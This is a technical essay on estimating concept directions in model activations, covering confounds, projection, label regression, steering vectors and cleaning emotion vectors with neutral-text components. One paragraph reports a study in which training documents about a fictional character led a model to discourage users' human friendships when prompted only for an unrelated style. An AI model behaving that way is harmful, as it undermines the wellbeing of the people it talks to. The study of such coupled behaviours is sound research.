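The overlap between concepts is often moderate. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) took 100 pairs of contrasting sentences for each of three concepts (sentiment, political leaning and expressions of depression) and found the 20 leading directions for each concept in five language models. Removing the political directions leaves, on average, 81.8% to 96.5% of the squared length of the other concepts' directions. Removing the sentiment directions from the depression directions, or the reverse, leaves 66.8% to 77.9%, which is close to the running example. Two random sets of 20 directions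 would overlap by less than 1% in spaces of this size, so even the political directions overlap with the others more than chance would predict. Some of this overlap may come from topic or wording, which these sets of directions also capture. The percentages are computed from the geometry alone, so they don't show how removal would change a model's output.

### Overlap in the model and correlation in the data

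Papers use words such as "entangled" both when a and b share a component, which is a fact about the model, and when y and z are correlated, which is a fact about the dataset. Either can occur without the other.

If a and b overlap but the concept and the nuisance are uncorrelated, the difference of means is already a. Projecting out b then removes the probe's remaining response to the nuisance, with the loss shown in the table. If the concept and the nuisance are correlated but a and b are orthogonal, the difference of means is a + rb, and projecting out b recovers a without loss.

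We can't distinguish these cases by the cosine between two estimated directions. From the same texts, the estimate for the concept is a + rb and the estimate for the nuisance is b + ra. If a and b have length 1 and are at right angles, and r is 0.5, the cosine between the estimates is 0.8. If a and b instead have a cosine of 0.6 and r is zero, the cosine between the estimates is also 0.6. The estimates therefore look more entangled for the pair that doesn't overlap in the model.

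This matters because people often "purify" a direction by projecting out the estimated direction of another concept. In the running example, the estimate for the nuisance is (1.3, 0.4) instead of (1, 0). Projecting it out of (1.1, 0.8) leaves about (−0.13, 0.42), which gives the score 0.26y − 0.13z. Before the projection, flipping the nuisance moved the score 85% as far as flipping the concept did. After it, flipping the nuisance moves the score 50% as far, in the opposite direction. In general, any direction d at right angles to b + ra satisfies d · b = −r (d · a), so its score is proportional to y − rz and still depends on the nuisance, but with the opposite sign.

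The remedy is to correct both estimates for the correlation before projecting anything. With u = a + rb and w = b + ra,

a = (u − r w) / (1 − r²)

and the same formula with u and w exchanged gives b. For our numbers, (1.1, 0.8) − 0.5 × (1.3, 0.4) = (0.45, 0.6), and dividing by 0.75 gives (0.6, 0.8), as it should. Balancing by weights, as in the previous section, has the same result.

Fitting a classifier instead of subtracting averages does not avoid the problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, a probe that maximises its margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples) will use a correlated feature even when the concept's own feature would be enough. For example, if one class is at (1, 1) and the other at (−1, −1), a boundary that uses only the first coordinate has a margin of 1,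 while one that uses both has a margin of 1.41, so the probe uses both.

Correlation between concepts can also make a correct projection look like a failure. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) constructs a toy language in which one axis encodes a verb's grammatical number and a perpendicular axis encodes its lemma, or dictionary form. Some lemmas occur mostly in the singular and others mostly in the plural, so the lemma still predicts number after the number axis is correctly projected out. Making number unpredictable would require erasing the lemma too, which would leave nothing of the representation.

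### When two properties always move together

Like balancing, projection runs into trouble if every frightening story takes place at sea and no calm one does. Then z = y, and the mixture model becomes

h = m + y (a + b) + noise

We could add any vector to a and subtract it from b without changing the data, so no linear operation on those data can separate the two. The difference of means for fear is the same vector as the one for the sea, and projecting one out of the other leaves zero. This *identification limit* applies to the dataset, not to the model. If we learn b from other texts, such as calm stories at sea and on land, we can project it out of a + b and get a* as usual.

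Near the limit, we can still estimate a, but imprecisely. When we fit a and b together, the variance of the estimate of a is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with uncorrelated labels. This factor equals the 1/sin² θ in the table, because r is the cosine of the angle between the two columns of labels. At a correlation of 0.5, we need a third more texts for the same precision. At 0.9, the correlation in the study of grammatical number in GPT-2 described earlier, we need about five times as many, and at 0.99 about 50 times as many.

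*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) varied such correlations. Probes recovered the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5 and less well above that, which roughly fits these factors. One kind of sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations using only a few features at a time, kept its score up to a correlation of 1. This need not contradict the limit, because sparsity is an assumption added to the data. Also, if the test examples are just as correlated, a feature that follows y + z scores as well as one that follows y.

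### Projecting concepts out of one another

Beards and neckties often occur together in photographs of men. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied such pairs in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. They estimated a direction for each attribute in two image classifiers by a least-squares fit of the activations to the labels, which for yes-or-no labels is the difference of means apart from its length. Correlated attributes got similar directions. They then adjusted all the directions together to minimise

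misfit to the labels + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the directions, so CCᵀ contains their cosines, and the second term penalises any pair that is not at right angles. The weight α sets the strength of this penalty.

The directions became almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average they ranked images with an attribute above images without it nearly as well as before, although "pale skin" improved and "young" got worse. The ranking got much worse when α was very large. The researchers also added the necktie direction to the internal representation of an image generator. The original direction added moustaches and glasses along with the tie, while the adjusted one mostly added just the tie. The evidence for this difference consists of example images.

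Their removal test is more convincing because they created the correlation themselves. They stamped a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to predict "blond" from the stamp. They also put a white box in 50% of the stamped photographs and 10% of the unstamped ones. Removing the original stamp direction from the activations helped only slightly on stamped test images and clearly reduced accuracy on clean ones. Removing the adjusted direction worked well on both.

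This success makes sense if the model encodes the stamp and the box at nearly right angles and the overlap comes from the data. If a and b are perpendicular and equal in length, the estimates a + rb and b + ra lean towards each other by the same amount. Turning both outwards equally until they are perpendicular recovers a and b exactly, whereas projecting one estimate out of the other turns the projected estimate past its true direction. The penalty treats both directions alike, so it should behave more like the equal turn. I would be more cautious about "smiling" and "mouth slightly open", another pair with similar directions. Their directions may well overlap in the model itself, in which case making them perpendicular would impose a separation that the model doesn't have.

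*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* used better-matched data. It studies two factors in jealousy, whether another person did better and whether the narrator cares about the domain. For each factor, a language model wrote 200 pairs of short scenarios meant to differ only in that factor. The researchers projected the other factor and a placebo, the day of the week, out of each factor's direction, then scored new scenarios that mixed the factors. In eight models, both factors had substantial positive weights in a regression predicting the jealousy score, while the weekday's weight was near zero. Steering with the projected directions also shifted the models' jealousy ratings as intended, while steering with the weekday direction barely changed them.

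So the projected directions still carried the two factors. It is less clear whether they needed projecting, since the matched pairs should already have removed most of the correlation, and the weekday was chosen because it has little to do with jealousy.

Small overlaps can add up when there are many concepts. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), the direction for agreeableness had cosines of 0.33, 0.25, −0.55 and 0.37 with those for conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. If those four were perpendicular to one another, projecting out all of them would remove 62% of agreeableness's squared length, although no single one accounts for more than 31%. The four probably overlap, so the real figure may well be lower. Making all the trait directions perpendicular reduced their dependence on one another but made steering much less effective. In the end, the researchers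 orthogonalised only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

### Angry and happy voices

The clearest case of a projection that removes too much comes from speech. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) tried to steer Moshi, a speech model that listens and speaks at the same time, towards four emotions. For each emotion, Kuli ran 800 recordings through the model as if Moshi were producing them, averaged the activations and subtracted the average activations for neutral recordings.

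Steering with the angry direction mostly produced happy speech. An automatic emotion classifier gave the steered speech average scores of 0.18 for angry and 0.33 for happy, while real angry recordings scored 0.72 for angry. The angry and happy directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 24, one of the three layers where Kuli added the directions. A linear probe at that layer could tell angry from happy 75% of the time, so the activations did contain the distinction.

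Kuli therefore computed the direction that the four emotion directions had most in common, their first principal component, and removed some or all of it from each. Full removal moved the cosine between angry and happy from +0.69 to −0.56, which is roughly what geometry alone would produce. If three vectors have equal lengths and equal cosines between them, projecting out their average direction always makes those cosines −0.5, however similar the vectors were before. Angry, happy and surprise were close to this arrangement, with cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 to the shared direction. The −0.56 is therefore not evidence that Moshi represents anger and happiness as near-opposites.

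Those cosines also give the cost. Full removal left only 12% to 21% of the squared length of these three directions. Kuli then rescaled every direction to the same strength, which magnified whatever remained, noise included, by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9. The classifier's scores for the requested emotion, from 240 sentences per setting, were:

| Shared component kept | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprise |
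|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.184 | 0.503 | 0.647 | 0.139 |
| Half | 0.288 | 0.510 | 0.644 | 0.044 |
| A quarter | 0.119 | 0.534 | 0.658 | 0.043 |
| None | 0.016 | 0.205 | 0.701 | 0.031 |

Removing half of the shared direction made the angry voice more angry than happy (the happy score fell to 0.162) and made the words easier to recognise. Removing all of it left almost no anger. Surprise got worse at every step. Sad had a cosine of only 0.245 with the shared direction and hardly changed, which suggests the changes in the other emotions were not just a side effect of altering the vectors.

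Kuli describes angry, happy and surprise as high-arousal emotions, so arousal is plausibly what they share. Arousal is a nuisance when telling an angry voice from a happy one, but an angry voice without it doesn't sound angry. Some of the shared component may instead be ordinary nuisance variation tied to the speakers, because the cosines between emotions fell by about a third when Kuli built the directions being compared from different speakers. That could be why removing half of the shared component helped, but the test used one model, one classifier and no human listeners, so the best fraction to remove is still unknown.

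Perpendicular directions don't guarantee independent behaviour. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained a model on documents about a fictitious character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. When prompted only for the rubber-duck style, the model discouraged friendships in 45% of its responses, compared with none for a model that had not seen the documents. Activation steering could also bring out the second behaviour. Projection removes the overlap between two vectors at one layer, but it doesn't remove any connection that later layers make between the two behaviours.

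## Detecting a concept and steering with it need different directions

The projected vector a* is a good detector because its score doesn't change with the nuisance. Adding it to an activation is a different operation, and there it overcorrects. In the running example, projection leaves (0, 0.8), which points along the unit vector (0, 1). In terms of the encoding directions,

(0, 1) = 1.25a − 0.75b

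so adding this vector raises the concept by 1.25 units and lowers the nuisance by 0.75. If a is fear and b is the sea, the steered story becomes more frightening and also moves inland. The encoding direction a has the opposite problem, since adding it changes only the concept, but its score as a probe includes the nuisance:

| Direction | Score as a probe | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded difference of means, (1.1, 0.8) | 1.3y + 1.1z | concept +1, nuisance +0.5 |
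| Encoding direction a, (0.6, 0.8) | y + 0.6z | concept +1, nuisance unchanged |
| Projected direction a*, (0, 0.8) | 0.64y | concept +1, nuisance −0.6 |

A vector can be free of the nuisance in both columns only if a and b are at right angles. If a and b have length 1 and are 80° apart, adding a* lowers the nuisance by 17% of the amount it raises the concept, which may be too little to matter. At the running example's 53°, the figure is 60%.

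### Recovering the encoding direction from labels

To find a in confounded data, we can fit the mixture model itself, choosing m, a and b to minimise

Σ |hᵢ − m − yᵢ a − zᵢ b|²

over all the texts. This is an ordinary regression for each entry of the activation, with the concept label y and the nuisance label z as predictors. I will call it *label regression*.

Doing it in two steps shows why it works. First we regress the activations on the nuisance label alone, which gives the slope b + ra = (1.3, 0.4), and subtract z times that slope from every activation. What remains is

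h − m − z (b + ra) = (y − rz) a

so b has dropped out and every residual lies along a. For a frightening story at sea, the residual is (1.6, 0.8) − (1.3, 0.4) = (0.3, 0.4), or 0.5a. For a frightening story on land, it is (−0.4, 0.8) + (1.3, 0.4) = (0.9, 1.2), or 1.5a. Half the difference of means of the residuals is then

(1.1, 0.8) − 0.5 × (1.3, 0.4) = (0.45, 0.6) = 0.75a

The direction is right, and dividing by 1 − r² restores the length. We used the same arithmetic in the previous section to correct the two estimates before projection, but for steering we can skip the projection.

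Label regression keeps the part of a that lies along b, which projection removes, because the amount it subtracts from a text's activation depends on the text's label and not on the activation itself.

The regression requires a nuisance label for every text in the training data, though not for the texts we later steer. The labels also have to be accurate. If 10% of the nuisance labels in the running example are wrong at random, the regression returns a + 0.21b, so more than 40% of the confound remains. An unlabelled nuisance stays in the estimate to the extent that it correlates with the concept after we account for the labelled ones. If the concept's direction reverses or changes with context, as truth did under negation, the regression also needs a column for the product yz.

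Chemists call this method *classical least squares*. They regress the spectra of samples on the known amounts of every constituent, which gives an estimate of each constituent's pure spectrum. If they have some of the pure substance, they can measure it to check the estimate. *Inverse calibration* fits a regression vector that predicts the amount of the analyte from the spectrum. This vector is a detecting direction, not an estimate of the analyte's spectrum. Fitting it requires reference values only for the analyte, so inverse calibration is the practical choice for fruit and grain, where nobody knows the amount of every constituent. It can also suppress an interferent that nobody has identified, as long as that interferent varies in the calibration samples.

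### Why a weight can be large where there is no signal

Neuroscientists encountered this distinction when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as maps of brain activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the detecting direction a filter and the encoding direction a pattern. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in size, although the second sensor records none of the brain signal. In the mixture model, the brain signal's direction is a = (1, 0) and the heartbeat's is b = (1, 1), and the weights are at right angles to b.

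A channel whose average is the same in both classes can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's average differs. The noise has variance 1.02 in the first channel and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has 0.04. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), and the weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92. The noise in the two channels tends to have opposite signs, so adding the second channel cancels some of the noise in the first.

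Haufe and colleagues prove a formula for getting from weights to patterns. Let x be the centred data, W a matrix with one detecting direction per column, and ŝ = Wᵀx the resulting scores. We want patterns A such that x = Aŝ + ε, with the remainder ε uncorrelated with the scores. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives Σₓ W = A Σ_ŝ, and therefore

A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

where Σₓ and Σ_ŝ are the covariance matrices of the data and the scores. With a single detecting direction w, the pattern is proportional to Σₓ w, the covariance of each channel with the score. In the example above, the difference between the classes adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of the first channel, making it 3.27. The pattern is then

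(3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

and the weight on the empty channel is gone.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a distractor made up 60% of the data and the signal 10%. The weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised the correlation to 0.65 to 0.76, depending on the penalty, while converting the weights into patterns raised it to 0.96 to 0.99. So regularising a probe does not turn its weights into an encoding direction. The covariance of each channel with the label, which here amounts to the difference of means, did as well as the converted weights.

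This is also why the formula doesn't remove confounds by itself. In the running example, the detecting direction (0, 1.25) is a perfectly corrected probe, with a score of exactly y. But the covariance of that score with the activations is a + 0.5b = (1.1, 0.8), so converting only that probe brings the confound back. Haufe and colleagues warn that most of the analyses they discuss cannot separate correlated brain processes. The full formula can separate the concept from the nuisance here if W also contains a detecting direction for the nuisance, (1, −0.75), whose score is exactly z. Multiplying by Σ_ŝ⁻¹ then performs the same subtraction as label regression and returns a and b.

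Chemists give a similar warning about regression vectors, the coefficients of a fitted calibration. Boulet and Sabatier (2020), in *Further investigations on the relationship between the O-PLS preprocessing and the NAS*, treat these coefficients as an estimate of the net analyte signal. The estimate can show features of the other constituents and lack features of the analyte. They call its interpretation "tricky" and want other information to confirm it. In the previous section's two-wavelength example, the weight was negative at a wavelength where the analyte absorbs. For a language model, the tokens most similar to a probe's weight vector may therefore partly reflect the nuisances the probe cancels.

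### Learning both directions

Image-model researchers have already begun to separate the two directions. The usual *concept activation vector* comes from a classifier that predicts the labels t from the activations Z. The least-squares fit that Erogullari and colleagues started from, called a Pattern-CAV, predicts the activations from the labels:

classifier: minimise ‖t − Zw − c‖² + ‖w‖²
Pattern-CAV: minimise ‖Z − twᵀ − c‖²

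where c is a constant offset in each fit. With only one label in the regression, the second fit gives a + rb, which explains the similar directions for beards and neckties. Regressing on all 40 attribute labels at once would be an alternative to making the directions perpendicular, and it would leave in place any overlap that belongs to the model.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn a detecting and an encoding direction for each concept without using labels. They find detecting directions by clustering the activations of image patches, then estimate each encoding direction as

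Cov(x, score) / Var(score)

This is the one-concept formula again, and it fails when concepts are correlated, as when a patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree. They therefore compute it using only patches that contain the concept, assuming that the amounts of different concepts are independent within that group. This requires a concept that comes in degrees. With a yes-or-no label, y doesn't vary among the positive examples, so restricting the patches this way would not help a difference of means.

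On artificial data with three concepts, two distractors and known concept amounts, this subsampling recovered the true encoding directions, while using all the patches was less reliable. The complete method also recovered them without being given the amounts. The typical error in the estimated amounts rose from 0.06 to 0.31 without a penalty that keeps each detecting direction at right angles to the other concepts' encoding directions.

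The true encoding directions in real networks are unknown, so Doumanoglou and colleagues changed an image's pixels to raise a detector's score and recorded which way the activations moved. In two image classifiers, about 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine above 0.7 with that movement. This is decent evidence because the movement depends on how the network turns images into activations, not just on the formula. However, the optimised images can look very unlike photographs, and a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45°.

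They also give a rule for changing a concept that uses both directions. If w is the detecting direction, scaled so that w · a = 1, and t is the score we want, then

h′ = h + (t − w · h) a

To steer, we use the detecting direction to measure how much the concept score must change, then move along the encoding direction to change it. In the running example, a calm story at sea has h − m = (0.4, −0.8), which scores −1 along the detecting direction (0, 1.25). To raise the score to +1, we add twice the encoding direction a and get (1.6, 0.8), the activation for a frightening story at sea. If we moved along the detecting direction instead, we would reach the same score at (0.4, 0.8), but the nuisance would fall from +1 to −0.2.

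### Probing and steering in language models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the distinction in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within each class. A very large λ gives Δμ, and a smaller one gives a direction better suited to detection.

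The mixture model shows what happens in between. Suppose the nuisance has variance v within each class, b has length 1, and every entry has independent noise with variance σ². Then the formula multiplies the component of Δμ along b by

(σ² + λ) / (σ² + λ + v)

and leaves the rest in proportion. This is a partial projection. In the running example v is 0.75, so with σ² = 0.25 and λ = 0 the component along b shrinks from 1.1 to 0.275. Adding the resulting vector has the effect a − 0.33b, which already overcorrects for the nuisance.

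Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions' steering effects when each direction changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was always closer to Δμ than the best probe was. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for Δμ. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ.

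The gap was smaller for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well as Δμ and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. The intermediate direction's advantage shrank or disappeared when the same kind of text was used for both probing and steering. For steering models towards saying they didn't know an answer, the probe and Δμ were about equally effective in two of the three models. So reusing a probe can make steering much less effective, but it doesn't always. Since Δμ still contains any confound in the data, the comparison doesn't show whether label regression would steer better than the probe or Δμ.

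Steering vectors and probes also have to be converted differently when we move them between models. If a matrix M converts activations of model A into activations of model B, a steering vector v becomes Mv. A probe w was trained on A's activations, so B's activations must be converted back by a matrix N before w can score them. This is equivalent to scoring B's activations directly with Nᵀw. Using these rules, Sadeghi and Becker found that transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect.

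Researchers still steer with probe weights. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports near-perfect control, but it counts a success when the same probe gives the concept a probability near 1 or 0. Adding the probe's weight vector w to an activation h always raises the probe's score, w · h, even if the output doesn't change. The steering strength needed also varied widely, with medians of about 4 to 12 and a maximum of 249. *RAPTOR* also controlled sentiment in generated text better than a rival method, which is more informative because it measures the output.

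### What later layers do with the added vector

The case for steering with a depends on later layers responding to the added vector as they would to a text with more of the concept, and they may not. If a later layer measures the nuisance by taking the dot product with b, adding a raises that measurement by 0.6, while adding the projected vector a* leaves it unchanged, so a* would be better for steering. If the layer instead uses a direction at right angles to a, adding a leaves the measurement unchanged and adding a* lowers it.

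Training should favour the second arrangement, because predictions get worse when a layer responds to fear as if it were the sea. But a model with more features than dimensions can't separate all of them perfectly, so the real arrangement may lie between the two. We can't determine this from the geometry at one layer. We would have to steer with both vectors, at strengths that change the concept equally, and measure the nuisance in the output. Projected vectors can steer, as the cleaned emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues do.

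Some results are harder to reconcile with the linear model. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, computed differences of means for the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Across three models and five concepts, some of these vectors detected a concept well but consistently suppressed it when added. Later heads that also detected the concept shifted as if it were absent. Torop and colleagues used this shift to decide when to reverse a vector's sign, which improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

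In the mixture model, adding *a* can never lower the concept if *a* is estimated correctly. Some of the reversals could have come from a confound or from later layers counteracting the change, as Patrawala and colleagues observed between adjacent layers. Torop and colleagues treat the shift in later heads as a symptom rather than an explanation. Their vectors also change one head at a time, so the reversals may be less common for vectors added to the whole residual stream.

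A concept can also be present at a layer where adding its direction does nothing. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found this for five families of factual concepts in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Steering worked best where the concept could be read linearly from the activation using the model's own output step. Across five models, this readability had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. So a good estimate of a is not enough for steering, and the choice of layer may matter more than the choice between a and a*.

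The effect of steering also depends on its strength. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered reasoning models with vectors for mathematical concepts, then had the unsteered model reread the output to measure how much of each concept it contained. At a strength of 0.3, the vector moved its own concept in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts in the larger model and 36 in the smaller one. In a separate test on texts about narrower concepts, the vector for the broader concept stopped working as intended at strengths of 1.3 and above. Subtracting it at 1.3 raised the measurements of all 136 concepts, including the one it was meant to lower. A comparison of two steering vectors at a single high strength could therefore favour either one for reasons unrelated to a or b.

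## Removing the main components of neutral text

Projection requires the nuisance directions, which we have so far assumed are known. One way to find them is to collect text that lacks the concept and see how the model's activations vary across it. For example, if none of the texts is emotional, the differences between their activations should come from other things, such as topic or style. Anthropic researchers cleaned their emotion directions this way in April 2026, and several groups have since repeated the procedure on open-weight models.

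### From stories to cleaned vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The researchers ran the stories through the same model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the stories for each emotion and applied grand-mean centring. The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers added a correction. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed the principal components. The first component, u₁, is the direction in which the neutral activations vary most. The next, u₂, has the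 most variance among directions at right angles to u₁, and so on. With λⱼ for the variance along uⱼ, they took the smallest number k of components for which

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … ) ≥ 0.5

and projected them out of every emotion vector.

They used the cleaned vectors in most of their later experiments, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The projection smoothed some of the token-to-token fluctuations in the emotion scores, but they report that their qualitative findings also hold with the raw vectors. They think some confounds from the stories probably remain.

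Removing these components works well in the running example. Suppose the neutral texts all have y = 0 and half of them take place at sea. Their activations are m + b and m − b, plus noise, so the first component is b. Projecting it out of the confounded estimate (1.1, 0.8) gives (0, 0.8), the correct a*. When we estimated the nuisance direction from the same texts as the concept, we got b + ra, and projecting that out reversed the sign of the confound. That can't happen here because the concept doesn't vary across the neutral texts, so it can't correlate with the nuisance.

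The equivalent in chemistry would be to measure many blanks with different interferents and remove the main components of their spectra. A chemist who mixes the blanks knows they contain no analyte, but nobody can be as sure that a text contains no emotion.

### What has to be true of the neutral text

The procedure assumes that the nuisances vary across the neutral text, that the concept hardly varies, and that the directions with the most variance are the ones worth removing.

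The nuisances a neutral set covers depend on what the set contains. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) rebuilt the neutral set from the published prompt, because the original transcripts were never released. The rebuilt set has 500 dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, on the same 100 topics as the stories. Topic therefore varies in the neutral set, as it should, but it already cancels in the averages because every emotion has 12 stories on every topic. For a balanced nuisance like this, the projection only replaces a with a*, which helps detection but not steering.

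Averaging doesn't remove confounds that are unbalanced between concepts. If desperate characters tend to narrate in the first person and calm ones in the third, the difference between "desperate" and "calm" includes a difference in narration. Dialogues with an assistant have no narrator, so narration might hardly vary in the neutral set, and the projection would then not remove the confound. Neutral stories would match the stories about desperate and calm characters more closely.

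Leftover emotion in the neutral text causes a different problem. Suppose that in the running example the variance of fear in the neutral texts is a quarter of its variance in the stories. If fear is uncorrelated with the sea in the neutral texts, the first component tilts about 7° from b towards a. After the projection, flipping the nuisance moves the score 18% as far as flipping the concept does, in the opposite direction. If fear and the sea instead have a correlation of 0.5 in the neutral texts, the tilt is 14° and the score moves 37% as far. Hollowell screened the dialogues for emotional content, which helps, but a broad property such as arousal (how activated or calm an emotion is) may be hard to keep out, since even a conversation about spreadsheets can be animated or calm.

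Variance is also an imperfect guide to what we should remove, because it depends on how often the nuisance changes as well as on how much it changes the activation. If the share of neutral texts set at sea drops from half to 5%, b stays the same, but the variance along it falls to 19% of its original value. The sea component may then fall below the 50% cut-off, even if the sea is the worst confound in the stories.

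A concept can have high variance too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a truth direction accounted for 0.5% to 29% of the variance in a model's activations across seven tasks. In two of the tasks, the activations varied more along the truth direction than along any direction at right angles to it. Truth varied by design in these datasets, so its share could be much smaller in neutral text. Still, a rule that treated large components as nuisances would have removed much of the concept in those two tasks, so the method depends on keeping the concept constant in the neutral text.

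### One component with 99% of the variance

The clearest evidence that the correction can help comes from two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used 7,417 comments from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. For each of eight emotions, they subtracted the mean of the other seven from that emotion's mean. Their neutral set was 12,810 comments labelled neutral in the same collection, which match the emotional comments much more closely than dialogues match stories.

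At the layers Khan and colleagues studied, the first component explained 99.74% of the neutral variance in the smaller model and 99.12% in the larger one. They point out that any threshold from 30% to 70% would therefore remove only this component. Any threshold up to 99% would do the same.

They compared raw and cleaned vectors using AUROC, cosine similarity, steering and probes. The AUROC is the probability that a random comment with the emotion scores higher than a random comment without it, so 0.5 is chance. For the cosines, they built a valence direction (the four positive emotions minus the four negative ones) and compared it with a difference of means between positive and negative texts. For steering, they added and subtracted the valence direction at 5% of each activation's length and measured how much this changed the log-probability of answering "positive" relative to "negative".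 The probes predicted sentiment from a text's scores along all eight emotion directions.

| Measure | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, cleaned | 3B, raw | 3B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion AUROC, average over layers | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine of valence with sentiment, tweets | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Cosine of valence with sentiment, film reviews | 0.041 | 0.599 | 0.232 | 0.551 |
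| Steering response, tweets | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.276 | 1.214 |
| Steering response, film reviews | 0.101 | 0.799 | 0.342 | 1.208 |
| Sentiment probe accuracy, tweets | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Sentiment probe accuracy, film reviews | 81.9% | 81.8% | 79.1% | 78.2% |

We can use the cosines to estimate how much of each raw vector was nuisance variation. If the removed component is unrelated to sentiment, the raw cosine equals the cleaned cosine times the fraction of the vector's length that remains after the projection. For tweets, that fraction is 0.076/0.717, or 11%, in the smaller model and 25% in the larger one. On this estimate, about 99% of the smaller model's raw valence vector, by squared length, was nuisance variation. The fraction should not depend on the dataset, but the film reviews give 7% and 42%, so the assumption is only roughly right.

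This also explains the steering results. Khan and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length before adding it, and most of a raw vector's length comes from nuisance variation. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the raw valence vector had less effect than the strongest of 50 random directions, while the cleaned vector had more. On tweets, the cleaned vector did nearly as well as the sentiment direction, which had responses of 0.398 and 1.305.

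The cleaned vectors had a small advantage in the cosine and steering comparisons, because Khan and colleagues chose the layers by how well the cleaned vectors detected emotions. The AUROC in the table is an average over all layers, so this choice doesn't affect it.

### Are massive activations responsible?

A single direction with 99% of the variance in ordinary text is odd, and it is unlikely to be a topic or a style. A more likely cause is *massive activations*, a few entries of an activation that are enormously larger than the rest. They typically occur at the first token of the input. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), they appear within the first few layers, then stay almost constant, and act like a bias term that doesn't depend on the input. Setting even the largest few to zero makes the model collapse. (Cleaning a concept direction carries no such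 risk, since it leaves the model's own activations alone.)

Qwen2.5 models are known to have such large values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found entries of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is between the two models in size, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, just one or two components explained 50 to 90% of the variance there, while in models without them it took hundreds.

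A massive activation that is nearly the same for every input can still produce variance, and in Khan and colleagues' data the likely cause is that comments differ in length. The study averaged over all of a comment's tokens except special and padding tokens, so the first word was included. If g is the massive activation at that word and T is the number of tokens, the average contains g/T. An entry of 8,000 contributes 800 to the average of a 10-token comment and 400 to that of a 20-token comment, and both are much larger than ordinary entries. The first component would therefore point along g, and a comment's position on it would mostly reflect 1/T.

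The raw emotion vectors would have the same problem. If comments expressing gratitude were typically 10 tokens long and angry ones 15, their averages would differ by about 8,000 × (1/10 − 1/15) ≈ 270 in that entry. The raw gratitude direction would then mostly reflect how short the comments were, and the projection would have corrected a length confound that the massive activation had magnified.

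This explanation is an inference that fits the published numbers. We could settle it quickly by checking whether the first component's score follows 1/T and whether the component disappears when we leave out the first token. If it disappears, leaving out that token is the better correction, because it needs no neutral text and can't remove any of the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues start averaging at the 50th token, so their averages already exclude the first.

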